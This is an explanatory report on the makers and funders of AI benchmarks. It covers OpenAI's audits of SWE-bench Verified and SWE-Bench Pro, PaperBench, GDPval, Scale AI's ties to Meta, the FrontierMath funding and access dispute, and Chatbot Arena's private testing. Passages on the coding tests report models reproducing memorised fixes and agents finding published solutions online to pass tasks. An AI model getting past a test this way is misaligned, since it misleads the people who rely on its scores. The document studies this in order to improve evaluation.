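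Humanity's Last Exam published most of its questions, answers and written solutions in January 2025, which allowed FutureHouse to audit two subjects by July and Alibaba to check the whole exam later without the makers' help. The makers, FutureHouse and Alibaba all looked at the same questions, so readers can see where they disagree and judge the disputed answers themselves, whereas for FrontierMath readers have to trust Epoch AI's count of its own errors.

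Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee a quick audit. MMLU's questions were public from 2020, but Gema and colleagues didn't publish their systematic check until June 2024. By then, developers had been reporting scores on the virology questions for years.

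## Developers and data companies as makers and sponsors of tests

AI developers build tests mainly to learn what their own models can do, and data companies also use tests to attract customers. Both can afford experts that most university groups can't, but they benefit from certain results. The best-documented cases are three tests from OpenAI, several from data companies, and FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid the nonprofit Epoch AI to write.

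### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI sells access to its models and has a set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, for tracking whether they are becoming dangerous. The company tracks, among other things, how well a model can work on its own, and in 2024 it wanted to measure this with SWE-bench, the Princeton test made from real software faults.

Some of the tasks turned out to be nearly impossible. In one, the model is told only that a program ignores one of its settings, but to pass, its fix must also produce a warning in the exact words that programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. Such tasks make models look less capable than they are, which is a serious error in a test meant to detect danger.

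OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject a good solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so.

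The rule removes many good tasks too. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of three reviewers does so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

so more than a quarter of the sound tasks would go. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had removed some tasks that no model could fairly be expected to solve. A company paid for about 5,100 reviews to check the test, which a Princeton group had invented. Two of the Princeton researchers, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, are among the 16 authors.

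By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole test, so a model that failed them and solved all the others would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%.

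Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, it recalled a setting that the hidden tests required but that was missing from the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could quote word for word a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes.

Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, so OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the test. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and it published examples that outsiders could check. Another reason to move on was that the tasks were short. Epoch AI considered the error rate relatively low but found that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

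### PaperBench and GDPval

OpenAI also made PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, to measure how well models work on their own. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use the benchmark under their own safety rules.

The grading works like a tree. At the top is the whole paper, which branches into its main results, then into smaller steps, and finally into single requirements that the agent either meets or doesn't. Each branch has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the branches below it. If an agent gets 60% on a branch with weight 2 and 30% on one with weight 1, the combined score is

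(2 × 60% + 1 × 30%) / 3 = 50%

Writing these requirements took several weeks for each of the 20 papers, with help from one of the paper's authors. At three weeks per paper, that would be more than a year of work. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI uses its o3-mini model as the judge.

An OpenAI model grades OpenAI's competitors, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, with 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts. OpenAI keeps a further set of papers for internal use. Outsiders who can only afford the cheaper version, which skips running the code, get only a rough estimate of the full score. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48.

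GDPval has a more obvious connection to what OpenAI sells. It tests models on office work, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. From each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

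Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, after passing a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task went through an average of five human reviews. An average task takes an expert seven hours, so doing all of them would take about 9,200 hours.

To grade a model, experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's without being told which is which. OpenAI did this for 220 of the tasks. It ran each model three times and had three people grade each result, which makes

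220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980

comparisons per model, or nearly 14,000 for the seven models in the study. The average comparison took over an hour. At the $100 an hour that GPQA's experts earned, this would cost about $1.4 million, although the true figure could be much lower because graders sometimes ranked several pieces of work together. Few university groups could pay for this. OpenAI offers an automated grader, which agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with one another 71% of the time.

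Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best on OpenAI's test, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. The graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The test was useful to OpenAI anyway, because the graders explained their choices. They most often rejected GPT-5's work over formatting. For example, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. OpenAI instructed the model to inspect its files before handing them in. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Unlike a university group, a company can use a test to fix its own product, which gives it a reason to make one even if the published ranking embarrasses it.

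### What data companies sell

Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and services to businesses and the US government. It also publishes the SEAL rankings, which use secret questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A developer that does badly on one of these tests may conclude that it needs more expert-written data, which Scale sells.

SWE-Bench Pro spread quickly. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety, which had worked with Scale on Humanity's Last Exam, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and then withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

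The audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used AI agents and people. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the whole test are broken. The Decoder reports that in one task, the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two.

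The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% were sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but the engineers considered that the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. On the rest, models presumably guessed the missing requirements or already knew the solution. Jain's team at Cursor showed that agents had been finding published fixes online.

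Scale's other well-known recent test is the Remote Labor Index, which it also made with the Center for AI Safety. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as animation, product design and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 18 authors from the Center for AI Safety and 16 from Scale AI. The 18 include three of MMLU's seven authors, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Steven Basart. They too continued to make benchmarks after leaving universities, now with a data company as a partner.

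Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells their work to developers, released a similar test, the AI Productivity Index, in October 2025. It covers investment banking, consulting, law and primary medical care, all fields in which Mercor supplies experts. The test therefore shows potential customers where their models are weak and what kind of experts Mercor can find. A university group can't earn money from a test this way.

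### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that ranked Meta's models against their competitors. Meta became Scale's largest outside shareholder and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

News organisations soon reported that Google and OpenAI were cutting back their business with Scale. The two developers seem to have worried mainly about training data. A developer's orders reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, and no developer wants a competitor to know that. This concern can do a data company a lot of harm even if its rankings are fair.

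The investment didn't stop other developers from using Scale's tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro eight months later, and when it withdrew the recommendation, it cited faulty tasks and did not mention Meta. The Remote Labor Index lists Wang among its last five authors, where senior authors usually go, although he had joined Meta months before the paper came out.

Outsiders have less reason to worry about SWE-Bench Pro than about SEAL, because the coding test's tasks were public and OpenAI could audit them. Nobody outside Scale can audit SEAL's secret questions, so developers have to trust Scale to keep the questions from Meta. An outside body could hold them instead, or at least compare how Meta's models rank on Scale's tests and on similar tests by other makers, before and after June 2025. A sudden improvement only on Scale's tests would be a warning sign. Meta's investment does not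 by itself show that Scale has changed a score.

### The FrontierMath agreement

Epoch AI is a nonprofit, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned. Under the agreement, OpenAI gets the problems and all but 50 of their solutions. Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

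Almost nobody knew that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath when Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, while no earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The acknowledgement was a single sentence in a footnote and left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

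More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use them. In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained in an online post that information had been withheld from the contributors, as Fortune (2025) reports. Some critics thought that contributors who wanted to help measure dangerous abilities had unknowingly helped a developer build them.

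Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open. He said OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Critics replied that a developer that can run the problems as often as it likes can benefit without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders can't verify this.

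Epoch AI published the ownership and access terms later in January. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them, so it was responsible for at least part of the secrecy. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information.

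Besiroglu described the 50 problems as a set that OpenAI hadn't seen and that let Epoch AI check results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the set was still in development, and under the published terms OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its 25.2%, Epoch AI had no finished set to check it with.

OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores have sometimes been much higher than Epoch AI's. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported as much as 32%, while Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power. The two also tested o3 and o3-mini on different sets of problems, 180 at OpenAI and 290 at Epoch AI. None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have trained on the answers, but they do show how much a developer can gain from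 testing its own model.

Epoch AI got better terms for Tier 4, the later set of research-level problems. The original version had 48 unpublished problems. OpenAI received 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and their solutions.

### Scores on the problems OpenAI can't see

If OpenAI's models had benefited from the company's access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. Epoch AI published this comparison for three models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. These results all predate the corrections of June 2026.

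| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see. Training on the answers would produce the opposite pattern, and Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results.

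But the 20 withheld problems may be easier. If the two groups were equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro, a gap as large as the 32 points observed would occur only about 3% of the time. If the withheld problems are easier, a model could benefit from leaked answers and still score lower on the leaked problems.

The result for Tiers 1–3 points the other way, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring 10 points higher where OpenAI has the solutions. The standard error of this difference is

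√( 0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53 ) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 points. Epoch AI is therefore right that the gap isn't statistically significant, but the 95% range runs from about −5 to +25 points. The comparison can't distinguish between no advantage and a very large one.

A better method is to look at a competitor's model on the same problems, because that model can't have had the solutions. OpenAI's advantage would be

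(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the score of OpenAI's model, B is the competitor's score, 1 marks the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and 0 marks the rest. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% and 55% on Tier 4, a gap of −30 points. If a competitor scored 10% and 40%, its gap would also be −30, and OpenAI would have no apparent advantage. If the competitor scored 10% and 50%, the advantage would be 10 points. Epoch AI runs models from many developers on these problems, so it could calculate this for every pair of leading models. Averaging over many models would also reduce some of the noise, though with only 20 withheld problems in Tier 4 much of it would remain.

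Funding from other developers hasn't obviously led Epoch AI to report better results for them. xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 on Tier 4 and provided computing credits. The model scored 2%, partly because Epoch AI generally counted connection failures as wrong answers. Epoch AI published the score, having signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication. These terms were much better than those it first had with OpenAI.

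### Conflicts of interest and biased scores

There is plenty of evidence that companies that make tests have conflicts of interest, but much less that their scores are biased. A company has a conflict of interest if it gains from a particular result. Showing bias requires evidence that the scores differ from what a fair test would have given.

Anthropic's models came first on both PaperBench and GDPval at launch, so OpenAI evidently didn't design these tests to make itself look best. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company can choose which of its tests to publish, and outsiders don't know which ones it withheld. It can also choose what to test. OpenAI had good reasons to measure office work, but GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, and tasks that require first working out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these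 gaps and found that models did worse when given less background information. Anyone who treats the results as a measure of whole jobs will therefore overestimate how useful the models are.

Data companies can favour their customers without meaning to, as Truong and colleagues warned about Scale AI. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Bansal and Maini argue that a company that sells training data and also runs private tests may use the same contractors for both. A model trained on those contractors' work could learn their habits, such as favourite kinds of question and ideas about what a good answer looks like, and score better on their tests. Outsiders could check whether Scale's customers' models do better on its tests than on comparable ones from other makers, but they would need the customer list, which data companies usually keep private.

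The clearest evidence of distorted scores concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best one will score about two standard errors above its true level on average. A developer that can submit only one version gets no such benefit. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's votes, which they could use to train models that voters like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with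 its own models in the ranking, and Arena disputed parts of the analysis, but the effect of picking the best score follows from arithmetic alone.

Private access to the test caused the distortion, even though Arena was still a Berkeley project for most of this period. OpenAI, but not its competitors, had that kind of access to most of FrontierMath.

Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that the funders of many well-known evaluators also support groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. Evaluators also get more attention for frightening results than for dull ones. Developers may welcome frightening results because a model that seems dangerously capable also seems impressive. Leicht suggests that evaluators should become ordinary businesses and leave the campaigning to others. This would remove one conflict but create another,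 because most of the paying customers in this market are developers.

The case for company-made tests is strongest when outsiders lack the money or access to do the work. OpenAI could pay for thousands of expert reviews and comparisons, and its audits of two coding tests helped everyone who used those tests. Its staff can test its models before release and know how to get the best performance from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This view benefits its members, because under the practices the Forum describes, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they can examine. Still, an outsider can't test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

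### Disclosure

The easiest remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest. Epoch AI now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. The mathematicians needed this information before they wrote their problems, and readers needed it when OpenAI announced the o3 score.

Naming the funder isn't enough, as the December 2024 footnote showed. A useful disclosure would also cover who owns the questions, who can see them and their answers, whether the funder can block publication, and what else the maker sells to the companies it tests. For a data company, that last item would include which developers buy training data written by the same contractors who wrote the questions.

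Disclosure helps others check whether a score is fair, though it doesn't make the score fair. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's results on the two parts of FrontierMath only because Epoch AI had withheld some solutions and published the number of problems in each part.

### A pooled fund

Developers could also pay for independent tests without choosing who makes them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to

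0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

at the low end and $50 million at the high end. The fund would choose the assessors and pay them, so an assessor wouldn't lose a client by publishing a bad result.

Koivula and Tlaie want their proposed fund to pay people who assess models, but it could also pay people who write benchmarks. The smallest contribution would cover the questions for almost 80 tests like GPQA. The largest would slightly exceed everything Coefficient Giving has granted to Epoch AI since June 2022. Epoch AI approached several funders before it agreed to OpenAI's terms for FrontierMath, and a fund like this could have paid for the test without requiring ownership of it.

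Some of the plan's safeguards don't suit benchmarks well. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period, as auditors do. But a benchmark is more useful if the same people maintain it for years, because changes in the questions or scaffold make old and new scores hard to compare. The fund also couldn't stop a developer from hiring an assessor's staff or buying a stake in a data company. Koivula and Tlaie list future jobs and shareholdings among the threats to independence, and Scale AI's deal with Meta involved both.

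Contributions would probably have to be compulsory eventually, because a developer that refused to pay would still benefit from tests others funded, and one that disliked its results could leave. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would raise the first contributions, which is practical because it already runs a smaller safety fund. But this would put the companies that the independent system is meant to check in charge of starting it.

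### Deciding who should make which test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, published by Oxford's AI governance institute, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose matching each test to a type of maker. They consider four types: a government, a contractor hired by a government, an outside group funded by a grant, and an AI company. They use nine criteria to help sort the candidates, first by who is capable of making the test and then by who is suitable.

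OpenAI was capable of making GDPval, but so was anyone else with enough money to recruit and pay the professionals, since the test required no secret knowledge of OpenAI's models. An outside group with a grant would have been at least as suitable, and it wouldn't have had a product to sell to people in those occupations. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI mainly contributed money and organisation to a test that academics had designed.

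Few outsiders could make tests that need access to unreleased models or details of how a company trains them, so a developer may have to make these tests and let someone else check the work. Tests about weapons may require classified information, which gives governments an advantage in making them. A company partly owned by one of the competitors would be a poor choice to make a secret test that ranks competing products, even if it had the best experts.

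Classifying test makers doesn't fund them, and GDPval exists because OpenAI was willing to pay for it. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore also recommend supporting a market of independent makers, including through public tools, accreditation, and help in arranging access to developers' models. An accreditation body could require the disclosures that FrontierMath lacked at first and a larger withheld set, although the larger set would help only to a limited extent. With the solutions to 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 withheld, the gap between a model's scores on those problems and on the rest had to be about 15 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With half of the solutions withheld, it would still have to be more than 11 points.
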